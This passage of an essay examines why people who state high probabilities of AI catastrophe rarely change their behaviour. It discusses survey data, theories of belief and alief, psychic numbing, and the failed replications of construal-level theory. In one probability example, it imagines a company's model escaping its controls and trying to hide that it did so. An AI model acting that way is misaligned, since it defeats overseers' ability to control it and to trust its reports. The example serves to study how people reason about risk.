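An estimate can also rise without any sign of its consequences. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's estimates changed. Audience members estimated the probability that AI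 would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded, so their answers are conditional estimates, not overall ones.

Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the survey both before and after. They chose from ranges, and the median answer rose from "40–60%" to "60–80%", or from 50 to 70 percent using midpoints. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments giving a higher answer. None of the ten self-described experts went up, and two went down.

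The audience at a talk with that title is unlikely to resemble the public. Their median estimate was 50 percent before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent in 2023 to a similar question that did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the rise could reflect politeness towards the speaker, although responses were anonymous. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later to see whether the change had lasted.

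The survey also didn't measure behaviour. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent, but the statement placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so nobody had to choose between them. In the studies by Coleman and colleagues, enthusiasm faded when people had to choose. A stronger version of the Harvard study would admit a random half of the people who applied for tickets, then compare how many in each half had written to a politician or given money three months later.

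### Polls, votes and protests

Most Americans now tell pollsters that they worry about AI causing human extinction. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports two surveys. In a YouGov survey in October 2025, 53 percent of adults said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In a POLITICO poll in mid-September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, 63 percent said there was at least a moderate risk of this. The questions differ, so the ten-point gap doesn't show that concern rose. In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

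When pollsters ask about voting, however, AI trails other issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC survey in which 35 percent of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran. The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' leading priorities. In April, 6 percent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three biggest issues, while 93 percent named inflation, according to Punchbowl News'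 *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

The share of people who treated AI as a leading election issue, 35 percent, was about half the share who were concerned that it might threaten human survival. Some of that 35 percent must have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills. But a voter worried about survival can reasonably vote on an issue like health care, on which candidates nearly always differ. Her vote affects the risk from AI only if the candidates differ on AI and the winner could do something about it.

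People had much firmer opinions about AI when the decision was local. In the Quinnipiac survey, 72 percent opposed building an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes big majorities against data centres in the November exit polls. But people may object to the noise or the demand for power, so this is not good evidence that fear of extinction affects how they vote.

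SmarterArticles treats protest turnout as the most exact measure of the gap between belief and action. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in what PauseAI, one of the organisers, called the largest AI safety protest yet. That is a tiny number for a city of nine million, but it is a poor measure of whether Americans mean what they told pollsters in September, since the march took place in another country half a year earlier. One more marcher would also change very little, and turnout depends on whether anyone with a mailing list has invited people to come.

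### Whether a stated estimate is a belief

The last limitation Coleman and colleagues list is that stated beliefs may not entirely match true ones. The simplest explanation for such a mismatch is that many people have no estimate until someone asks for one. They then give a number that seems reasonable, and since they have never used it for anything, it doesn't affect what they do afterwards. The fall from 12 to 5 percent after a short lesson fits this explanation well.

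It fits Hubinger less well, because he has spent years working on the risk. Philosophers offer more interesting possibilities for people like him. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Tamar Szabó Gendler describes visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. They believe it will hold them, or they would not step on to it, but many tremble and hang back. Gendler calls the cause of the trembling an alief, an automatic response that joins an impression of how things are to a feeling and an urge to act. An alief can persist even when the person knows it is wrong.

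With AI, the mismatch would run the other way. An employee believes that the technology may kill everyone, but her quiet office, polite chatbot and colleagues planning their holidays give her an alief that all is well. This could explain why she feels calm, or why she agrees to the usual launch schedule without thinking. It is a weaker explanation of choices that take months, such as accepting a job, because she has time to let her belief overrule the alief, as the visitors do when they walk out onto the glass.

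The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would question whether someone who sincerely states a 20 percent risk, but otherwise lives as if there were none, fully believes it. He treats belief as a broad pattern of acting, reacting and reasoning as though something were true, so on his view this person is somewhere between believing the estimate and not believing it.

In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), Neil Van Leeuwen goes further and argues that some of what people profess is a different kind of attitude from factual belief. A factual belief guides a person in every setting and gives way to contrary evidence whether she likes it or not. What he calls a religious credence guides her mainly in particular settings, such as a ceremony, resists evidence, and helps make her a member of a group. (He does not mean "credence" in the decision-theory sense of a degree of belief.) He draws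 on research in Madagascar by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris, who found that villagers were more likely to say a dead man could still know and remember things if they heard a story that mentioned his tomb than if they heard one that described his corpse.

Van Leeuwen's theory is about religion, but it could also fit an AI researcher who gives her estimate in online debates and at safety reading groups, then plans a product launch at work as though she had no estimate. Neil Levy has objected that people's use of plainly factual beliefs also varies with the setting, so her behavior at work wouldn't by itself prove that her estimate was a credence in Van Leeuwen's sense. Many people who state estimates also revise them publicly when the evidence changes, which they should not do if the estimates are credences of this kind.

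### The charge of insincerity

A blunter explanation is that the numbers are marketing. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has promoted extinction as a story about its own genius, in which only exceptional people could build something so dangerous. He thinks insiders "now seem to believe this myth themselves", but only about half of the Americans in the POLITICO poll thought that AI leaders who issue warnings genuinely believe them. This distrust might also explain why the warnings have had so little effect on how people vote.

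Marketing is a poor explanation for high estimates from people with nothing to sell. Yampolskiy, who works at a university, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent. Bengio advises people to leave the frontier companies, which would hurt those companies if their staff did it. Someone who was only promoting a company would sound more alarmed in public than in private, but the employees who voiced doubts about their companies' strongest models in November spoke anonymously, and their comments were bad publicity for both firms.

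Personal sacrifices are a stronger reply, and the clearest example is Coxon's resignation before his equity vested. A resignation is good evidence that the person who resigned was sincere, but staying is almost no evidence either way. Suppose that half of the people who state high estimates mean them, and that each year 2 percent of those who mean them resign over the risk, compared with 0.1 percent of those who don't. Someone who resigns is then about 95 percent likely to have meant their estimate. Because nearly everyone in both groups stays, learning that a person has stayed lowers the probability only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent.

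Sacrifices also do little to rule out Van Leeuwen's explanation, because people fast, give away money and go on long pilgrimages for their religious credences. Sacrifices that nobody else sees are more informative. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. People who do that without telling anyone are unlikely to be performing for a group. But a rural house wouldn't protect them from extinction, so they may be preparing for a lesser disaster than the one in their estimates.

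### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different behaviour in situations that a company could observe or arrange.

| Explanation | Someone asks in private instead of in front of colleagues | Strong new evidence appears | A cheap way to lower the risk comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief | Gives the same estimate | Changes both estimate and plans | Takes it |
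| Belief with an opposing alief | Gives the same estimate | Changes the estimate, but habits lag behind | Approves of it, then lets it slide unless someone sets a date |
| Professed credence | Gives an estimate that depends on which group seems relevant | Changes little until respected members of the group do | Takes it if the group would notice |
| Marketing | Gives a lower estimate | Changes the estimate when that suits the company | Declines if it would cost the company sales |
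| No settled estimate | Gives a different number each time | Changes unpredictably | Decides on other grounds |

The option in the last column has to require little sacrifice, like the engineer's offer of a safety job at the same pay. Someone might refuse an option that requires a large sacrifice because they can do little to reduce the risk or because they have different values.

Comparing private and public answers would be the easiest test to run. A company could send an anonymous survey to a random half of its staff, send the other half the same survey with a space for their names, and compare the average estimates. Higher estimates on the named version would suggest that people raise their numbers to fit in or to promote the company. Lower estimates would more likely mean that staff are afraid to tell their managers how worried they are.

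## Testing for weak feeling and numbing

An employee who gives the same estimate in private as in public, and revises it when the evidence changes, probably believes it, but it may not frighten her. Many psychologists who study risk think that people take precautions mainly because a danger makes them afraid. Fear depends on images and memories, and nobody has a memory of an AI catastrophe. She could understand a 20 percent estimate, feel almost nothing when she thinks about it, and so never be moved to change her plans.

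Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, made this argument about genocide in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007). He wrote that death tolls, however large, "fail to spark emotion or feeling and thus fail to motivate action". Feeling about an AI catastrophe could be weak because people can't picture it, or because the number of deaths is too large to take in. Most of the experiments concern the size of the number.

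### Feelings as a guide to risk

Slovic is best known for the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by their affect, the quick feeling of good or bad that the thought of it brings. On this theory, people judge both the risks and the benefits of nuclear power by consulting their feeling about it instead of weighing the evidence. That would explain why someone who thinks a technology is risky usually thinks it has few benefits too, even though risky technologies are often useful, since few people would put up with them otherwise.

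Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, tested the theory in two experiments. In one, giving participants less time to reason strengthened the inverse relationship between their judgments of risk and benefit. In the other, participants read about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. Those who read that its benefits were high then judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment and again found that judgments of risk and benefit moved in opposite directions.

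The affect heuristic has held up as an explanation of how feelings shape people's estimates. An engineer who loves her work, for example, may give a low estimate because she thinks AI is safer than the evidence suggests. But the heuristic doesn't explain why someone with a high estimate carries on as before.

A related theory comes closer. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues proposed that people's feelings about a danger can differ from their reasoned judgment of it, and that when the two differ, behaviour tends to follow the feelings. They thought feelings respond strongly to how vivid an event is and only weakly to how probable it is.

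The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance of the penalty was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. When the penalty was an electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The students disliked the possibility of a shock but gave little weight to its probability. If people feel the same way about AI catastrophe, cutting the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent will bring them hardly any relief.

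In another of their experiments, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when they were certain to get what they chose, but preferred the kiss when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments in laboratories around the world, tried this one with about 7,000 people and found a very small difference in the opposite direction (*d* = −0.08). The project did not repeat the shock experiment, so that result could still hold, but it deserves less trust than it once had. The broader claim that fear and judgment can differ is safer, but behaviour doesn't always follow the feeling, since visitors to the glass walkway step onto it even while trembling.

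### How concern changes as the numbers grow

Writers use "numbing" loosely for several patterns. In psychophysical numbing, each further life at risk adds less concern than the one before, so concern rises more and more slowly. In a collapse of compassion, concern falls as the number of lives at risk grows. *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015), by Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and Marcus Mayorga, explains that people value two lives at less than twice as much as one in numbing, but at less than one life alone in collapse. Some researchers combine these patterns into an inverted U, in which concern rises up to some number of lives and then falls.

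Someone whose concern collapses as the death toll rises might care less about extinction than about a plane crash, whereas someone whose concern only flattens out still cares more about eight billion deaths than about any smaller number.

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, looked for these patterns in the brain. In 2019 they scanned 25 people in Britain as they read 200 short headlines about real events. Each headline gave the country, the cause and the number of people in danger, which ranged from one to tens of thousands. Two seconds later the participants learned whether those people had lived or died. In other trials, the participants themselves could lose credits in a lottery.

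Activity rose in several brain regions when more credits were at risk. When more British lives were at risk, activity did not rise in any region and fell in many, including one that helps people take another person's point of view. For lives abroad, activity in many of the same regions was higher for groups of 2 to 500 than for single people or larger groups. The researchers tested for this inverted U partly because they had noticed it in their plots, so it needs confirmation from new data.

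Less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean less feeling, even though the results for British lives look like a collapse of compassion. After the scan, the same participants rated headlines about larger numbers of people as more negative on average. The researchers had also chosen three brain regions in advance for their response to other people's pain. In all three, the difference between the response to deaths and the response to survival grew with the number of victims. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler suggest that people can't imagine the perspectives of thousands of others at once, which could reduce brain activity without making anyone care less.

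The participants also imagined being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to prevent deaths from flooding. They gave an average of £13,175 to save one person in Britain, but only about £7 per person to save 10,812. The spending limit explains much of that fall, since even the full £100,000 would have been only £9.25 per person for the larger group. The smaller groups are a fairer test because few participants reached the limit. They gave £2,972 per person to save five people, or about £14,900 in total, which is 13 percent more money for five times as many lives.

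Total spending rose by about £14,000 with each tenfold increase in the number of lives, which fits numbing rather than collapse. If that pattern continued up to the world's population, which nobody has tested, participants would spend only about eleven times as much to save everyone as to save one person. The money was hypothetical, and the researchers advise caution until someone repeats the task with more people.

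### Where fear stops rising

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, studied fear instead of generosity. In most of their nine experiments, participants imagined a disease, factory accident or earthquake that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town, and rated from 0 to 10 how afraid they would be. Among 83 Spanish students, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10 (*d* = 0.64), but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. When the researchers asked Americans how many deaths would make them most afraid, the median answer was 100.

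Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think people especially dread losing their whole social circle, the hundred or so people they keep in regular contact with. For early humans, losing that group could have been fatal. But the number of deaths that frightened a participant most correlated only weakly (0.11) with the size of their own circle.

Some of the experiments were very small. One had 30 participants, about ten for each number of deaths. The researchers describe its rise in fear from 10 to 100 deaths as significant, but the figures they report fall short of the usual standard. There is better evidence that fear levels off beyond 100 deaths. The researchers give figures for five comparisons of 100 deaths with 1,000 in the participants' own town or country. The average change in fear, with more weight given to the more precise comparisons, is close to zero, with a margin of error of about half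 a point. By comparison, fear rose by between 1.2 and 1.8 points from 10 to 100 deaths.

Even someone who cares only about herself ought to grow more afraid as the death toll rises. In a town of 100,000, her own chance of dying is one in a thousand if a disease kills 100 people and one in a hundred if it kills 1,000.

But the levelling off doesn't explain why AI catastrophe frightens people so little. Extinction would kill everyone a person knows, so on the social-circle theory it should be about as frightening as a danger can be. In another of the experiments, German participants were more afraid of a disease that killed 100 people in Germany than of one that killed 10, but their fear of a disease in Egypt was low however many people it killed. Someone who thinks of extinction as something that happens to "humanity" may react to it as those Germans reacted to deaths in Egypt.

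### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how much this matters to people. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying, or between 80 percent dying and everyone dying.

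The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of this question, thought the step to killing everyone was the greater one because it destroys the whole future. The table shows how many of the people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order agreed with him.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
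| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Participants read a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

The low figures for the basic version are not a sign of numbing. Killing 80 percent of people causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20 percent, so anyone who counts each living person equally and ignores future generations should disagree with Parfit. Most participants seemed to ignore future generations, since a short reminder about them changed many answers.

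People devoted to reducing existential risk answered differently. Of the 28 who saw the basic version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 agreed with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues think this judgment may be an important motive for working on the problem, though people might also adopt it after they join the field. A 10 percent estimate is alarming even without this judgment, because a 10 percent chance of extinction means about 820 million expected deaths among people alive now.

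### The replications

If people feel little in response to statistics, they should feel more for a single child with a name and a face. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported the effect and tried to correct it by teaching participants about it. The participants then gave less to the identified child, but no more to victims described only by statistics.

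Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated part of that work in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no effect. Whether the victim was identifiable explained none of the variation in people's responses, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent (a *d* of about 0.11). An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley had combined 41 results and found a very weak effect, a correlation of 0.05. When Maier and colleagues corrected those results for journals' preference for positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002.

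Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that identifying victims increases donations only when there is a single victim. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,835 Americans, about fifteen times as many as in the original experiment. Participants read about either one sick child or eight, whose treatment would cost $500,000. Some also saw names, ages and photographs. They then said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give.

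Participants offered about $3 on average, whether they read about one child or eight and whether or not they saw names and photographs. They offered less only when the children were Russian. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, since more than a third of one group offered the full amount. But participants also felt no more distress or sympathy for one child than for eight.

This failed replication is also evidence of scope insensitivity, in which concern grows far less than the number of lives at stake. People offered no more when the $500,000 would save eight children than when it would save one. Majumder and colleagues point out that a larger tragedy ought to produce stronger feelings and larger donations.

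The study that introduced psychophysical numbing has a more mixed record. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that saving a fixed number of lives seems less valuable when more people are at risk. For example, people preferred saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the experiments with 4,799 participants in total. They found strong numbing both times they ran one experiment, but all three times they ran the other, people preferred to save the 4,500 from the larger group. One possible reason is that people answer differently when they compare the options side by side than when they see only one.

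### What the evidence supports about numbing

Scope insensitivity is the best-supported part of this literature. In several kinds of task, people offered little or nothing extra to save more lives. The evidence that concern falls as deaths rise is thin. Besides the brain scans, *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* cites an analysis of news and social media in which fear and anger were more common in texts that mentioned fewer deaths. But stories with few deaths are often about murders, which give readers someone to fear and be angry with. The largest tests did not find that a single identified victim has a special effect on people, so the idea is a poor basis for designing a warning.

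People may also undervalue a small reduction in a large risk, depending on how the choice is presented. In the earlier example, a six-month launch delay cuts the risk from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, a reduction of only a fiftieth. A manager who focuses on that fraction could dismiss the delay as trivial, even though it would avert millions of expected deaths.

These experiments are much weaker evidence that a lack of feeling stops people from acting. Majumder and colleagues found that people who felt more distress and sympathy offered more money. But the participants rated their feelings just after choosing an amount, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match it.

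An AI developer could test the link between feeling and action on its own staff. A random half could spend an hour reading the logs of an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face, while the others read a summary of the same facts. A week later, the company would ask everyone to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe and say how worried they felt, and count how many in each half had volunteered to help review the next launch. If people who read the logs were more worried and volunteered more often, but gave the same estimates, weak feeling was probably part of the problem. If they were more worried but volunteered no more often, something else is stopping them. The company would need about 400 people in each half for a good chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2, so a single team would be too small.

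### Counting a foreseeable rise in fear now

Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, has described a gap between his gut feeling and his reasoned estimate. He imagined burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but he could picture almost nothing when he thought about AI catastrophe, although he took the arguments seriously. When better models arrived, he felt more worried. Because his reasoning had already led him to expect roughly that kind of progress, he suspects that he had made a mistake.

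The mistake is easier to see with numbers. A consistent estimate equals the average of the estimates a person might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Suppose an employee says 10 percent today. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that one of her company's models will escape its controls this year and try to hide it. If that happened, she would say 60 percent, and if it didn't, she would say 8 percent. Her estimate today should then be:

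0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 8% = 23.6%

She can keep her 10 percent only if she changes one of the other numbers. She may be overestimating how likely such an escape is, or how strongly it would suggest catastrophe.

The same reasoning limits how likely a large increase can be. Suppose someone's estimate has probability *q* of becoming *x* times as large. That possibility alone contributes *q* × *x* times her present estimate to the average. Since the average must equal her present estimate, *q* can't be more than 1/*x*. Someone who says 1 percent today should therefore see at most a one-in-ten chance that she will later say 10 percent.

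Carlsmith found a problem of this kind in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 percent. These numbers implied that he would put the risk at only about 8 percent once such AI existed. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8 percent risk would make him. He soon more than doubled his 5 percent estimate.

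Expecting to feel more afraid later isn't always a reason to raise an estimate now. A nervous flyer may know that she will think a crash is likely once her plane takes off, but she won't have learned anything new about its safety by taking off. Carlsmith gives more weight to his future reactions to AI because he will have seen more evidence by then, though he admits this is a judgment call. Expecting to feel calmer when he saw the technology up close would be a reason for him to lower his estimate.

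Some increases are also predictable without being mistakes. If someone is 80 percent sure that she will take a long drive today, her estimate of the chance of an accident should rise when she sets off, since the drive is now certain, but only by a quarter. This can't explain why someone's estimate of AI catastrophe would triple when a new model performs about as well as she expected.

### The personal costs of feeling it

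People can correct an estimate without becoming more frightened, and trying to feel the risk can do harm. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a response to Carlsmith, a student named Nathan describes what happened when he came to believe on a gut level that he would die one day and that AI might cause a catastrophe. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, thought less clearly, put off his exams and didn't run his university's effective altruism group well. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thinks they improved somewhat, but not enough to justify the harm.

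Nathan warned that his experience might not apply to others. He had a history of obsessive rumination and was having other difficulties at the time. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. One person who replied knew of others whose mental health had suffered after they took pessimistic beliefs about AI to heart. Carlsmith replied that how to live with such feelings is a separate question from whether they are accurate, and that both deserve attention.

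Nathan's account is a clear exception to the theory that feeling leads to useful action, though we can't tell from one case how common such exceptions are. He had acted on his beliefs before he felt them, and once he felt them, his concern for others gave way to self-preservation. Similarly, if a company frightened its staff, more of them might look at rural property without any more of them working on safety.

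To counter numbing, Slovic wanted laws and institutions that would enforce a response to genocide, because he thought moral feelings were too unreliable to prevent it. An AI developer could similarly decide in advance which test results will delay a launch, so that the delay doesn't depend on how frightened anyone feels at the time.

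## Testing for distance and abstraction

Staff can agree on a launch rule more easily when they can connect a catastrophe to the model they are about to release, which may be hard if the catastrophe seems remote. Psychological distance is how far an event seems from oneself. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, distinguish four kinds. An event can be distant in time, be distant in space, happen to people unlike oneself, or be unlikely to happen.

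### From distance to abstraction to choices

A construal is the way someone pictures a thing, and its level is how abstract the picture is. Construal-level theory holds that people picture distant things more abstractly. A year before a friend's wedding, you might think of it as a celebration of the couple's love. The day before, you think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Defenders of the theory explain this by saying that abstract features change less with distance. The venue may change during the year, but the event will still be a wedding.

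The theory also holds that abstraction changes choices, because people thinking abstractly focus on why an action is worth doing, while people thinking concretely focus on how hard it will be. That could explain why people agree to give a talk next year and then regret it the week before the talk.

Applied to AI, the theory would describe an employee who knows why human extinction would be terrible but cannot picture how it would happen or the meeting where she should object. She supports caution in general but treats next month's launch as a scheduling question. She might even favour a six-month pause starting next year but oppose the same pause starting on Monday, when its drawbacks would be easier to see.

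This explanation fits someone who expects a catastrophe in 2070 better than the people who have given the best-known estimates. Hubinger and Turner both gave estimates for the next ten years. That still counts as distant in this research, where the distant condition is often "next year". But little about the catastrophe is remote for an employee who expects it within two or three years, because it would begin on computers that her employer or a competitor runs, and it would kill her family. If she also puts the chance at one in three, the theory implies that she would picture the event concretely and plan for it in detail. The theory can explain her inaction only if the catastrophe feels much further away than she says it is.

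### A test in 78 laboratories

In April 2026 a psychology journal published *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether distance makes people think abstractly. The researchers collected data from 11,775 people at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Half of the participants were 20 or younger. Each person took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance.

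The researchers measured abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, a list of 25 everyday activities with two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", a participant chooses between the concrete "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract "securing the house". The score is the number of abstract descriptions the participant chooses. Most of the experiments used a shorter version of the list.

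Two of the experiments repeated well-known studies. In 1998 Liberman and Trope had asked 32 people to imagine doing the activities tomorrow or next year. In 2006 Kentaro Fujita and colleagues had asked 68 students in New York to imagine doing them in a new apartment outside New York or outside Los Angeles. Calderon and colleagues found no suitable studies to repeat for the other two kinds of distance, so they adapted the same method.

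| Distance | Near version | Far version | Abstract choices, near | Abstract choices, far | Effect (*d*) | Original *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | New home near one's own city | New home near a distant city | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Social | Someone similar does the activities | Someone dissimilar does them | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 | none |
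| Likelihood | 95% chance that a friend will move house | 5% chance | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 | none |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and its margin of error, from 0.003 to 0.16, barely excludes zero. About 52 percent of the time, a random person who imagined next year would choose more abstract descriptions than a random person who imagined tomorrow. The original result implied 74 percent. With only 16 people in each group, Liberman and Trope could hardly have detected an effect this small.

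The social result was the opposite of what was predicted because the abstract descriptions on the form also tend to sound nicer than the concrete ones, and participants chose nicer descriptions for people who resembled them. When the researchers controlled for how nice the descriptions sounded, the social effect disappeared (*d* = 0.006) and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

The result is hard to attribute to participants not noticing the distance. People from the other experiments rated the far versions as feeling much further away, with effects from 0.98 for time to 1.98 for likelihood. The form can also detect abstraction, since people told directly to think abstractly scored much higher on it (*d* = 1.42).

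*Validating Measures of Mental Abstraction* (Mac Giolla, Luke and colleagues, 2024) tested seven measures from earlier research by giving 2,225 people the same kind of direct instruction. The instruction substantially changed scores on only two of them, the form and a measure of how concrete people's language was. Some of the older evidence for the theory may therefore concern something other than abstraction.

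The form also has weaknesses. It covers only one part of what the theory means by abstraction, the difference between thinking about why and thinking about how. In the experiment on time, five of the 19 activities showed the predicted effect and five showed the opposite. The activities were chores like painting a room, so the results are not direct evidence of how people picture a catastrophe. But construal-level theory is supposed to describe a basic feature of human thought, so if it can't predict how people think about chores, there is little reason to trust its predictions about catastrophes.

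### The defence of the theory

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, defends the theory. It attributes the failure to inattentive participants, people answering in a second language, poor translations, and weak or confusing versions of distance. It also objects that the checks on how distant things felt did not test the versions participants saw.

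Some of these objections make little difference to the result. About 17 percent of participants could not correctly recall the version they had read, but the effect of time was still 0.08 without them. Results were similar in the laboratory and online, and across the 15 languages. If careless administration had hidden a large effect, the most careful laboratories should have found it, yet results varied among laboratories by little more than would be expected by chance. A flaw that all the laboratories shared, such as a poor choice of wording, could still have weakened the effect everywhere. The complaint about the checks also has some merit, because people rated how distant "something taking place next year" felt, which isn't quite the same as how distant it felt to paint a room next year.

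The commentary includes a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication, both of which found an effect of time. The original test also found an effect, though a very small one, so the results are compatible. The important disagreement is about the effect's size. Even a *d* of 0.2, well above the test's margin of error, would leave unexplained most of the difference between people who act on a high estimate and people who don't.

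A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions the design and the measures. More broadly, it proposes revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures. Someone deciding how a company spends its time on this problem can't wait for those revisions, and should assume for now that any effect of distance on abstraction is small.

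### The rest of the evidence

One test with one measure could mislead, but two other checks on the literature gave similar results. The first, SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), was presented at a conference in Budapest. It repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies, each with 2.5 times as many people as the original, 6,513 in total. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation below 0.10 (a *d* of about 0.2).

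One such study failing to detect an effect would not prove much. With about 326 people in total, the average here, a simple comparison of two groups detects a true *d* of 0.2 only about 44 percent of the time. But if all 20 effects had been that large, the studies should have detected about nine. They detected one, so most of the effects are probably smaller than 0.2, unless unusual designs made them harder to detect.

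The other check was a reanalysis of *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that long served as the best summary of the field. The meta-analysis had found medium-sized effects of distance on both abstraction and later choices. Calderon and colleagues recount that when Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and corrected for journals' preference for positive findings, the effect on abstraction fell to nearly zero. The literature also contained far more positive results than studies of that size should have produced.

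The corrected figure is less decisive than it looks, because the method averages over several statistical models, including one that assumes no effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* points out that this can pull the estimate of a real effect towards zero. The blog is also critical of the theory, having published *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022). Its criticism of the method is a good reason to rely more on the new data than on the reanalysis.

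### Whether closer risks get more support

All this counts against the idea that distance makes people think abstractly. People may still do more about a risk that feels closer, but for other reasons, such as caring more about harm to themselves or giving less weight to later harm. There is evidence that distance affects choices, but much of it comes from the same literature of small studies, and the few attempts to repeat such studies have had mixed results.

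Two recent experiments set abstraction aside and test closeness directly. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event. The system writes an opening based on the circumstances a participant has described, then suggests a few words whenever she pauses, which she can accept or ignore.

The event in the first experiment (1,007 participants) was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the second (894 participants), it was a cyberattack on satellites. Participants wrote for six or seven minutes. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. Everyone then rated how close the issue felt and how much they supported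 action on it. The table shows how much higher the As-If Machine group scored, in standard deviations.

| Issue | Comparison group | Closeness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 |
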